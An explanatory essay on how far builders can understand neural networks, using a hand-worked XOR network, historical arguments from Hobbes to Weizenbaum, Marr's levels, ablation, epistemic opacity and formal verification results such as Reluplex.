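# How far AI systems can be understood by the people who build them

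## What builders write and what training produces

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They take in text as numbers and output a probability for each possible next piece of text. People write the program, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers it multiplies by. A builder can therefore know every line of the code and still not know why a model gave a particular answer. How fully the builder could come to understand why is an open question in computer science and philosophy.

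### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is relu (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed while the network runs. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it varies with the network's input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers.

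The exclusive or (XOR) function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Grosse's *Multilayer Perceptrons* uses it as an example of a function that no linear model can represent. A linear model computes a weighted sum a·x1 + b·x2 + c, so its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, as do its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But XOR's outputs add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

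One hidden layer with two neurons is enough. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a solution from the textbook *Deep Learning*, which comes to:

y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2 relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | First neuron: relu(x1 + x2) | Second neuron: relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

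The network's weights are nine numbers. Four 1s connect the two inputs to the two hidden neurons, 0 and −1 are the hidden neurons' constants, 1 and −2 are the multipliers at the output, and the output's own constant is 0. Someone with this list can compute any answer the network will give, but may never notice that it computes XOR. Someone else might know that the first neuron counts how many inputs are on, that the second responds only when both are on, and that the output is the count, minus two when both are on. That knowledge isn't enough to write down the list, because many lists produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying the three numbers that feed the second neuron by ten and changing −2 to −0.2 leaves every output the same.

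The label "XOR" is also limited because it covers only four inputs and does not cover others, such as (1, 0.5). A more general description is that y depends only on the sum of the inputs. It is 0 for sums below 0, rises in a straight line to 1 when the sum is 1, and then falls in a straight line for all larger sums. This description holds for every pair of numbers and gives 0.5 for (1, 0.5). Both descriptions are correct for the original four inputs, so a test on those inputs alone could not distinguish between them.

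### How training sets the weights

A person can work out the weights for an XOR network by hand. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, notes that in 1969 people could design such a network by hand for a known function but had no broadly effective way to find the weights automatically. For language, by contrast, researchers have no idea how to choose good weights in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, so they write a procedure that searches for them.

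A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, and compares the output with the correct answer. A formula turns the difference into a single number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats the steps with the new weights. *Neural Networks and the Simplist XOR Problem*, a course notebook, does this in a few lines of Python, starting from eight random numbers and repeating the loop 500 times.

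One training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose the network above has all its weights right except the last multiplier, which is −1 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1) it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. If the loss is the squared error, it is 1, and its slope with respect to the multiplier is 2 (twice the error, times the second neuron's activation, which is 1). With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier moves to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. If nothing else changes, ten such steps bring the multiplier to about −1.89. The other three inputs don't change it, since the second neuron's activation is zero for them. Nobody typed in the −2 or decided that one neuron should detect when both inputs are on.

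For a language model, the example is a snippet of text and the right answer is the next token (a word or part of a word). Builders usually then train the model further on sample answers and on rewards for good ones. The code for the basic loop is short. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the full algorithm for training and running a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and he describes everything beyond that as efficiency.

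In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argued that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the properties that result, and conjectured that the same is true of brains. The code is clearly shorter, but a reader can't use it to predict what the trained network will do. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges points out that nobody can tell from the training code which poem a model will write when asked for one, and that people find out by trying. This is why some researchers liken their work to gardening.

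### The same division at full size

Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the design choices behind a family of models whose weights anyone can download. For the 32-billion-weight version, Qwen3-32B, the team chose 64 layers, a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, and about 36 trillion tokens of training text in 119 languages. It trained the model in three stages, first on general text, then on more science, code and reasoning, then on long documents. It set the step sizes with formulas fitted to earlier experiments, but it did not choose the value of any individual weight.

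Qwen3-32B is a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer takes the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this way of describing transformers, in which the running list is called the residual stream. A layer that receives the list x first computes x′ = x + a(x), where a is attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. It then computes x″ = x′ + m(x′), where m is a block of neurons much like the ones above. With 64 layers, this makes 128 additions, and then a final multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

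Because every layer adds to the same list, the residual stream, a layer can use a result written many layers earlier. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found layers writing features (properties of the input that the network represents) into small portions of the stream, where later layers read them.

Reading the 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B at one per second, without sleep, would take a little over 1,000 years and leave the reader with the equivalent of the list of nine numbers. The largest model in the family, with 235 billion weights, would take about 7,400 years.

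Researchers can readily inspect the signals inside a neural network, but have difficulty sorting through them. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that a neuroscientist can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because he can see all the numbers but does not yet know what they mean.

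### Marr's levels of analysis

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem earlier. In 1982, David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the bill. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary, and its parts might be gears or chips.

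*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Builders start with a good understanding of the computational level because they wrote the training objective. They can also read every weight and activation, the raw material of the implementation level. They lack a similar understanding of the algorithmic level, which lies between the two, because training produces the algorithms and nobody defines them beforehand.

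Knowing a system's training objective can be enough to predict some of its failures without examining its internals. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report a test of this on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The prediction was correct, but it does not show what steps the model goes through when it counts.

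A description of the middle level can be too general to be informative. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without further interpretation one can only call the lists of numbers inside a network its "representations" and the whole run from input to output its "algorithm", a description that fits every network. They make the same criticism of some earlier uses of Marr's levels. Hamrick and Mohamed, in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), assigned the algorithmic level to the procedure that trains the network, which is useful for thinking about design but doesn't explain what the trained network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing level by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it.

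### Switching parts off

The most basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component or replace its output and see what changes. In the XOR network, setting the second neuron's activation to zero gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. Only the last output has changed, so the neuron matters only when both inputs are on. In gentler versions, researchers substitute the component's average activation, or one recorded while the network processed a different input.

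Ablation results are harder to interpret in large networks. Removing a part may make no difference even if that part was contributing to the output, because other parts do the same thing. Quanta Magazine describes cases of both redundancy and "self-repair", in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other components changed their behaviour to take over its function.

Even in a tiny network, removing parts need not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it by running each one with the rest of the network removed. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out some identifiable computation. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could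 be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. In further networks, the median number of interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

This abundance is probably due partly to XOR being so simple. Its four inputs, even with some noise added, rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so a more realistic task does not necessarily remove the problem. One response they consider is to judge an explanation by whether it lets people predict and control the network, rather than look for the one true explanation, though whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is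 for.

### Five things that "fully understand" can mean

Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, calls the common claim that people understand little of what networks represent "surprising and troubling". SE Gyges makes that claim outright. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "understand" means. Fully understanding a network could mean being able to compute its output, describe its algorithm briefly, predict its behaviour on new inputs, change one behaviour without disturbing others, or guarantee that it never does a certain thing.

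Builders can compute an AI system's output for any input by running the program. A language model usually picks its next token with a random draw, but the probabilities can be computed exactly from the weights and the input. Anyone who downloads the weights of Qwen3-32B can do the same without knowing how the model works, so understanding a model must mean more than being able to compute its output.

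The account of counting and subtracting gave a brief description of the algorithm, which the nine numbers alone did not. Some philosophers consider brevity central to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding a domain as having a structure-sensitive mental model that helps to predict and compress its data. By that standard, understanding a file of 32 billion weights involves compressing it, but there may be no short version. Gyges suggests that a network with nothing wasted could be its own shortest explanation, in which case nobody could grasp a large one.

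A description is more useful if it holds for cases nobody has tried. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that people usually want a manageable description that predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. The tent shape correctly predicts the output for the input (1, 0.5), while the label "XOR" does not. But good predictions can come without much explanation, as in the GPT-4 counting test. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point using the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe understood a little because he could forecast the position of Mars by interpolating from his tables. Newton understood more because he derived the orbits from a law of force, though he could not fully explain why the force took that form. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient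 for deep scientific understanding.

An engineer can test their understanding of a system by trying to change one behaviour without affecting others. In the XOR network, replacing −2 with −1 changes the answer for (1, 1) to 1, so the network computes "one or the other or both". The answers for the other three pairs of 0s and 1s stay the same, but the answer for (1, 0.5) also changes, from 0.5 to 1. In language models, even a successful edit can mislead researchers about where a concept is stored. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model have sometimes changed the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

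A guarantee is the most demanding of the five. The tent shape proves that the XOR network cannot output more than 1 for any input, which no amount of testing could have established. Testing can cover only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs to Qwen3-32B. Its vocabulary of 151,669 tokens allows more than 10^51 different ten-token texts, and the model accepts texts thousands of times longer. A guarantee requires an argument that covers all possible inputs at once. A description that leaves out part of the computation can support a guarantee only if it also establishes a limit on what the missing part can do.

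## The argument that makers understand what they make

People who build a machine usually know how it works, so it can seem odd that engineers have to investigate neural networks they built themselves. The view that they should not need to rests on four premises:

1. People made the network, along with the code that trains and runs it.
2. A machine contains only what its makers put into it.
3. Makers know what they put into a machine.
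4. Anyone who knows what went into a machine can work out how it produces its results.

If all four premises are true, the builders of a network can work out how it produces its results. Nobody disputes that people made the network. The other three premises have separate histories, and any one could be false while the rest are true.

### From Hobbes to Samuel

The idea that makers know what they put into a thing is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1656 that people can strictly prove things only about what they construct themselves. This included geometry, because people draw the figures they reason about, and politics, because people make the state. Since people don't make natural bodies, a physicist has to start from their effects and can only propose possible causes.

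In 1710 Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, turned this into the general principle that the true and the made are interchangeable. He thought that knowing a thing means knowing how its elements go together, and that only its maker knows this fully. He concluded that only God fully understands nature, but that people can understand mathematics because they made it. He later said the same of history, since people made the laws and customs it studies.

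Both philosophers set a high standard for what counts as making. Someone who draws a circle by keeping one end of a cord fixed and moving the other knows why every point on it is the same distance from the centre. That knowledge comes from carrying out the construction, and someone who only starts a process that ends in a circle may not have it.

The best-known source for the claim that a machine contains only what people put into it is Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning readers not to expect too much of it, but she did not suppose that its programmers would know the results beforehand. Her main example computes the Bernoulli numbers, a series that appears in many parts of mathematics,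 and its 25 operation cards are enough however far the series is continued. She pointed out that nobody has to work out a formula before the engine does, as long as somebody knows which operations to carry out.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, put the claim more strongly in *Science* in September 1960. He had written a checkers program that improved with practice, and he was answering the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had used such programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel denies that a machine is a genie or has a will. He says that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, barring the occasional malfunction. He attributes any intentions it seems to have to the programmer, who specified either those intentions in advance or the rules for deriving them from the original ones.

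The argument depends on what counts as "put in". The rules of chess fit on a page, and every possible game follows from them, but writing them down does not make anyone a good player. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules, Samuel is right that nothing else comes out, but makers may not know most of what they put in. If it covers only what the programmer had in mind, makers know it well enough, but a checkers program that discovers a better way to play has then produced something nobody put in. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "put in", and such a sense is hard to find for a program that learns.

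Samuel did not change his mind. In later comments on Wiener's *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called it level-headed, in contrast with the paper he had answered in 1960. Lovelace's position also still has defenders. An essay in The American Scholar argues that a computer is valuable because it cannot think, and so "preserves our thoughts in executable form". That is a fair description of a payroll program, but it is difficult to say whose thoughts the weights of a trained network preserve.

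### Turing, Wiener and Weizenbaum

Ten years before Samuel's reply, Alan Turing (1950) rejected the premise that anyone who knows what went into a machine can work out what it will do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us came from assuming that all the consequences of a fact come to mind with it, a fallacy to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone. In practice, someone has to work out the consequences, which takes time and can go wrong.

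Turing also doubted that makers would even know what was in the machine. He proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. But he thought the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent without knowing its inner workings.

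Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules ought to describe everything it will ever do and so cannot change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes other, more modest rules that hold only temporarily. In a modern network, the code that trains and runs it corresponds to the fixed rules, and the weights correspond to the rules that learning changes. Someone can know the fixed rules completely and still know very little about the others.

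Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the premise that a machine contains only what people put into it. He cited the learning checkers programs of the time, which reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to factors such as mobility and pieces lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener saw originality both in its tactics and in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

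Wiener conceded more than Turing did about understanding. He wrote that people may eventually be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build, but that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, or generations later. He compared the makers to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. People who can switch a machine off but do not know when to do it are in a similar position. Wiener therefore wanted human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance.

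Samuel and Wiener disagreed less directly than their tone suggests. A machine can have no will of its own, as Samuel insisted, and still work in ways that its makers understand too late. The checkers program supports Wiener's view on the narrower question of what the programmer knew, although it was a mild case. People had chosen and named the factors, and the machine only adjusted how much each one counted. Samuel could have printed out the weights and seen that mobility now counted for more. In a neural network, training also determines what the factors are, and they have no names.

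In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum extended the doubt to programs that do not learn. According to *The Limits of Computation*, the book centers on ELIZA, his own early chatbot, and on the claim that human thought does not reduce to logic. In one chapter, which circulates separately as *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that obeys every law, with more absolute authority than any emperor ever had. This is a very strong statement of the maker's position, but it concerns power, and another chapter, on incomprehensible programs, explains why power does not bring understanding. Teams patch large systems together over years. By the time a system is in regular use, many of its programmers have left, and no person or small group understands it any more. Most such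 programs rest on no theory from which a reader could work out what they should do. They consist of rules of thumb that worked in the cases somebody foresaw, plus additions to handle unforeseen cases.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had reached a related conclusion with less alarm. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, he called it a superstition that programming a task requires an extremely clear and precise formulation of what to do and how. If Minsky was right, makers can put things into a machine that they never fully understood, even if they type every line themselves. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg and Weizenbaum, 2023), a 1980 MIT report that the university has since put online, draws a practical consequence by closely tying a system's incomprehensibility to the need to take it on trust.

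### A short program, a large program and a trained network

The premises hold up best for a short program written by one programmer. For example, one problem in Turing's paper is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try 51, then 52, and so on until a number passes. It stops on the thirty-first try, at 81, because 8 and 1 add up to 9, and 9 squared is 81. The programmer may not have known the answer when writing the program, but can say what every line is for, why the program rejected 80 and why it stopped at 81.

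The maker of a short program can also have a huge advantage over an observer. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. At two seconds each, trying every number would take more than 500 million years, but Turing could work out any reply from the program. Whatever its flaws, the maker's argument is right that access to the workings can reveal more than any practical amount of testing.

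The premise that makers know what they put in is harder to defend for a large program written by many people. Somebody once had a reason to write each line, but those reasons are spread among many people, some of whom are gone. Understanding each module separately is also not enough. If 1,000 programmers each understand one module perfectly, there are still 499,500 pairs of modules that might affect each other, and no programmer's knowledge covers more than a few of them. The missing knowledge can still be recovered in principle, because each module was written for a purpose. Someone can read the comments, ask a former colleague, or study a module until its purpose becomes clear.

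Nobody had a purpose in mind for most of the parts of a trained network. A complete record of training would show how each weight reached its value, and in that sense the builders could know exactly how the network came about. For the last multiplier of the XOR network, the record would show a series of steps towards −2, each reducing the error, but it would not show what the −2 is for. Someone would have to study the finished network to find that out.

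Much of what ends up in the weights also came from people other than the builders. Turing noted that a teacher who can communicate only by rewards and punishments passes on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Language models get far more information than that from text. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would take about 228,000 years to read at five tokens a second, so nobody on the Qwen team could have read them all. Even someone who had would not know which regularities the model had learned from them.

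Making a thing, then, gives its maker knowledge of how it works only where the maker chose a part for what it would do. The builders of networks have some knowledge of this kind. They designed models such as Qwen3-32B so that each prediction can draw only on earlier tokens, and they know this holds for every possible input. They also know that a token passes through 64 layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces the next token. These are guarantees of the kind Hobbes had in mind, and the builders have them because they made the model. The guarantees limit how the model can compute but don't establish what it computes within those limits.

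A blogger who writes as Natalie offers a modern version of the old principle, and it shows the same limit. Citing Weizenbaum, she argues that the act of programming is critical to developing a human understanding of a program's logic, and she objects to code written by language models on that ground. If the objection is good, it applies at least as well to the models themselves, since no person wrote their logic either. Judging by what they wrote, Hobbes and Vico would probably have classed a trained network with natural bodies, whose causes people have to infer from effects.

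### Which steps does anyone need to know?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called the condition of Weizenbaum's programmers epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a program can be opaque to its user while it is clear to its author, and can become opaque to its author ten years later.

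Whether a process is opaque then depends on which of its elements are relevant. Sorting a million records with a standard method takes up to about 20 million comparisons, and no programmer follows them. But a programmer can prove that the method always leaves the records in order. The sort is opaque to anyone who merely reads its output if every comparison is relevant, but it is not opaque at all if only the method and its proof are.

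Producing one token with Qwen3-32B takes roughly 32 billion multiplications. If each of them is relevant, the model is opaque to human beings, and no research could change that. Yet by the same standard a long weather simulation is opaque to the meteorologists who wrote it, and many of them would say that they understand it rather well. They have a higher-level description, in terms of pressure and moisture, which they built into the program. Humphreys's definition clarifies, but does not answer, the open question of whether a network has such a description and whether people can find it.

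Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, has separated three things that people may want to see when they ask for transparency: the algorithm, or how the system works as a whole; the code, or how the program carries out the algorithm; and the particular run, including its input and hardware. A person can see any of these without the others. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's ideas, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

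Deep Blue was hard to understand mainly because it did so much calculation. It could examine about 200 million chess positions a second, or some 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position per second would need over 1,100 years to get through that many. But Deep Blue scored positions by criteria that chess players and engineers had chosen, such as the safety of the king. Anyone with the records could follow the line of play it rated best and see which criteria led to that rating.

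Creel's distinctions give an unexpected result for the three kinds of program discussed above:

| | Algorithm | Code | Particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's number search | Its author knows it | A few lines | Anyone can repeat the 31 tries by hand |
| A large program by many people | Each author knows a part | Readable, but too long for one person to master | Engineers can record it if they planned to |
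| A trained language model | Builders know the training algorithm and little of the learned one | Short and readable, with billions of weights attached | Researchers can record every activation |

A language model compares well with a large office system on the transparency of its code and runs, but its makers lack an account of the algorithm it learned, the middle one of Marr's levels. A company could publish its code, its weights and a complete log of a conversation, which is nearly everything it has, and readers might still be unable to say how the model arrived at its answer. A company can therefore formally meet a demand for transparency without telling anybody much if the demand doesn't specify whether it concerns the code, the runs or the learned algorithm.

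### "It is only matrix multiplication"

People who think the mystery is exaggerated often point out that a neural network is only matrix multiplication, which means multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers and adding up the results. This is nearly right, but a network also needs a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between the multiplications. Without one, they would reduce to a single multiplication, and the network would be a linear model that could not compute XOR. With that correction, the statement is true of every step in the program, and it rightly rules out any hidden ingredient outside the code.

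The mistake is the further inference from "we know all the operations" to "nothing more is going on inside". The XOR network, for example, has two output multipliers, 1 and −2. Changing them to 0 and 1 gives a network that outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, the logical function AND. Both networks multiply, add and apply relu in the same order and the same number of times, and differ only in their weights. Someone who knew only the operations could not tell which function either network computes.

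"Nothing more" is true here if it means that no additional stuff or force is at work, but false, even for nine numbers, if it means that no further description of the network would be true and informative. SE Gyges fully accepts that a language model is autocomplete and a bundle of statistics, and objects only to the word "just". He remarks that rivers are just water, but that he learns almost nothing about any given river from knowing this.

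The same applies to "it only predicts the next token", which describes a task but not how the model does it. Text contains sums, so a good predictor of text has to complete some of them. Gyges notes that it could do so only by memorising every possible addition, which is impossible, or by working out some way to add. A table could hold all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, over two billion times the number of weights in Qwen3-32B. A model that reliably added ten-digit numbers could not be looking up the answers. "Next-token prediction" would describe that model as accurately as it would describe one that had memorised the two-digit sums and guessed the rest.

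Researchers can settle some of these questions only by looking inside the model. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies model internals at Anthropic, told O'Reilly in 2025 that his team often finds that a model selects words several tokens before it writes them. The team also found that the same neurons respond to the idea of someone being tall in English and in French. These findings are compatible with a model predicting one token at a time, though many people assume otherwise.

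This reply shows that the operations the builders wrote do not determine the learned algorithm. It does not show that the algorithm is sophisticated, still less that the model thinks or understands. The same operations are also compatible with a plain lookup table. Someone who argues that there must be a mind in the model because nobody knows how it works reaches the opposite conclusion from the builders' argument, but also bases it on facts that do not determine the learned algorithm.

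### "Grown, not built"

Researchers often call language models "grown" to express the gap between making and understanding. Ameisen calls a system "almost grown" when nobody has described by hand what should happen at each logical branch. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Ameisen's colleague Josh Batson also describes the models as grown rather than built. In October 2026, Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional called the comparison between a plant and a bridge a truism that happens to be true.

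The comparison shows why the premise is weak. A gardener chooses the seed, soil and watering, which all affect the result, but that doesn't mean the gardener knows how leaves make sugar. The comparison also fits how researchers work. Ameisen points out that few people would analyse an ordinary program by ablation, but that this is how one would try to understand a mouse.

Saying that models are "grown" explains why building one isn't enough to understand it, but doesn't show that its builders could never come to understand it. Biologists know a great deal about leaves, which nobody designed, so people can understand things they didn't make. Vico would have denied that biologists know leaves in the full sense, but by that standard almost no natural science would count as knowledge.

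The comparison also leaves out a large advantage that AI researchers have over biologists. A plant physiologist has to work to get any measurement, and the attempt may damage the plant, while AI researchers can inspect every signal in a network. They can also copy a network exactly, which biologists cannot do with a mouse, then change one number and run both versions on the same input. Even so, Ball puts the complexity of a frontier model's computations close to that of biochemistry.

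Ball's other comparison is with steam engines, which people used for a long time before they knew the physics behind them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, and thermodynamics took shape as a science around 1850. Engineers greatly improved the engines in the meantime, partly by trial and error, and the attempt to explain them helped create thermodynamics. The example is good evidence that people can build a working machine without understanding it. It also gives some encouragement to researchers who hope for a science of neural networks, though one success does not show that a compact theory can explain every useful machine.

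But the engineers lacked nearly the opposite of what the builders of networks lack. An engine builder in 1800 could explain what each valve and rod was for, because somebody had put it there for a purpose. He did not know the general law that limits an engine's efficiency. Carnot's work led to that law, under which no engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work than 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, however the parts are arranged. The builders of a language model know the general procedure by which training changes the weights, but cannot say what most of the parts are for. With a law of training comparable to Carnot's, they might know how well any network of a given size could perform, and they would still have to find out how a particular network does it.

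## What mathematics proves about explaining a network

Carnot found a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, however well it is built. Some researchers believe there are also fundamental limits on how well people can understand neural networks. Several theorems show that no general method can answer certain questions about networks, or that none can do so quickly. But these theorems rest on assumptions that a trained language model may not meet, and some concern tasks that explaining a network doesn't require.

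### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written, such as "outputs 0 for every input". He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a procedure could recognise programs that output 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that ignores its input, runs P and then outputs 0. The new program outputs 0 for every input exactly when P stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

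This argument depends on programs that might run forever. Qwen3-32B always finishes computing its next token, because the computation ends after 64 layers. It also accepts only a finite number of inputs, since its vocabulary is finite and its input has a maximum length. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, and someone could in principle settle any question about its outputs by running it on every possible input, just as four rows settle what the XOR network does with 0s and 1s. But the ten-token texts alone would take about 2 × 10^26 years at a billion billion texts a second.

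The theorem comes closer to applying when a model can write notes and read them back with no limit on time or storage, because such a system might never stop. Even then, it rules out a checker that works for all systems but not a proof about one particular program, such as the proof for the sorting method.

### Proofs about relu networks

Nobody has to run a network on every input to get a guarantee. The XOR network accepts any pair of numbers, so it has infinitely many inputs, but four cases cover them all. A relu neuron is either active, passing its total on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. If s stands for x1 + x2, the cases are:

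| First neuron | Second neuron | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | s is 0 or less | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | s is between 0 and 1 | s |
| Active | Active | s is 1 or more | 2 − s |
| Inactive | Active | Never: s would have to be below 0 and above 1 | None |

Together these cases make up the tent shape, so checking them is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

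The same method works for any relu network, because the network is linear once each neuron's state is fixed, and computers solve linear problems quickly. But n neurons give up to 2^n cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a verification method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Given enough time, though, a computer can always solve this problem, unlike the one in Rice's theorem.

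Katz and colleagues then proved properties of networks with too many cases to check one by one. They used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports it when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

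Their program, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's total and output as separate numbers and at first lets them break the relu rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same group, explains that during this process the inequalities often imply that a neuron must be active or must be inactive, which removes half of the remaining cases. In the XOR network, once the second neuron is active, s is at least 1, so the first neuron must be active too. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, also notes that the program often does not need to split a neuron into two cases.

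NP-completeness doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular trained network. Proving things about language models is much harder, partly because they have far more neurons and partly because attention multiplies activations by one another, so a transformer isn't linear even when the state of every neuron is fixed. Someone also has to write down the property to prove in mathematical terms. A condition like "the other aircraft is at least this far away" is an inequality about the input, but nobody knows how to write "the user is planning a crime" that way.

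A proof of this kind also doesn't explain how the network works. Katz and colleagues wanted automatic proofs because they considered large networks incomprehensible to humans. A pilot could have a guarantee that the system never gives a certain piece of bad advice, even if nobody knew how it chooses among the good ones.

### The search for circuits

People often try to explain a network by looking for a circuit. A network with 300 components has 2^300 possible circuits, since each component can be in the circuit or out of it. This is the same as the number of cases for an ACAS Xu network. Testing all of them at a trillion per second would take about 6 × 10^70 years.

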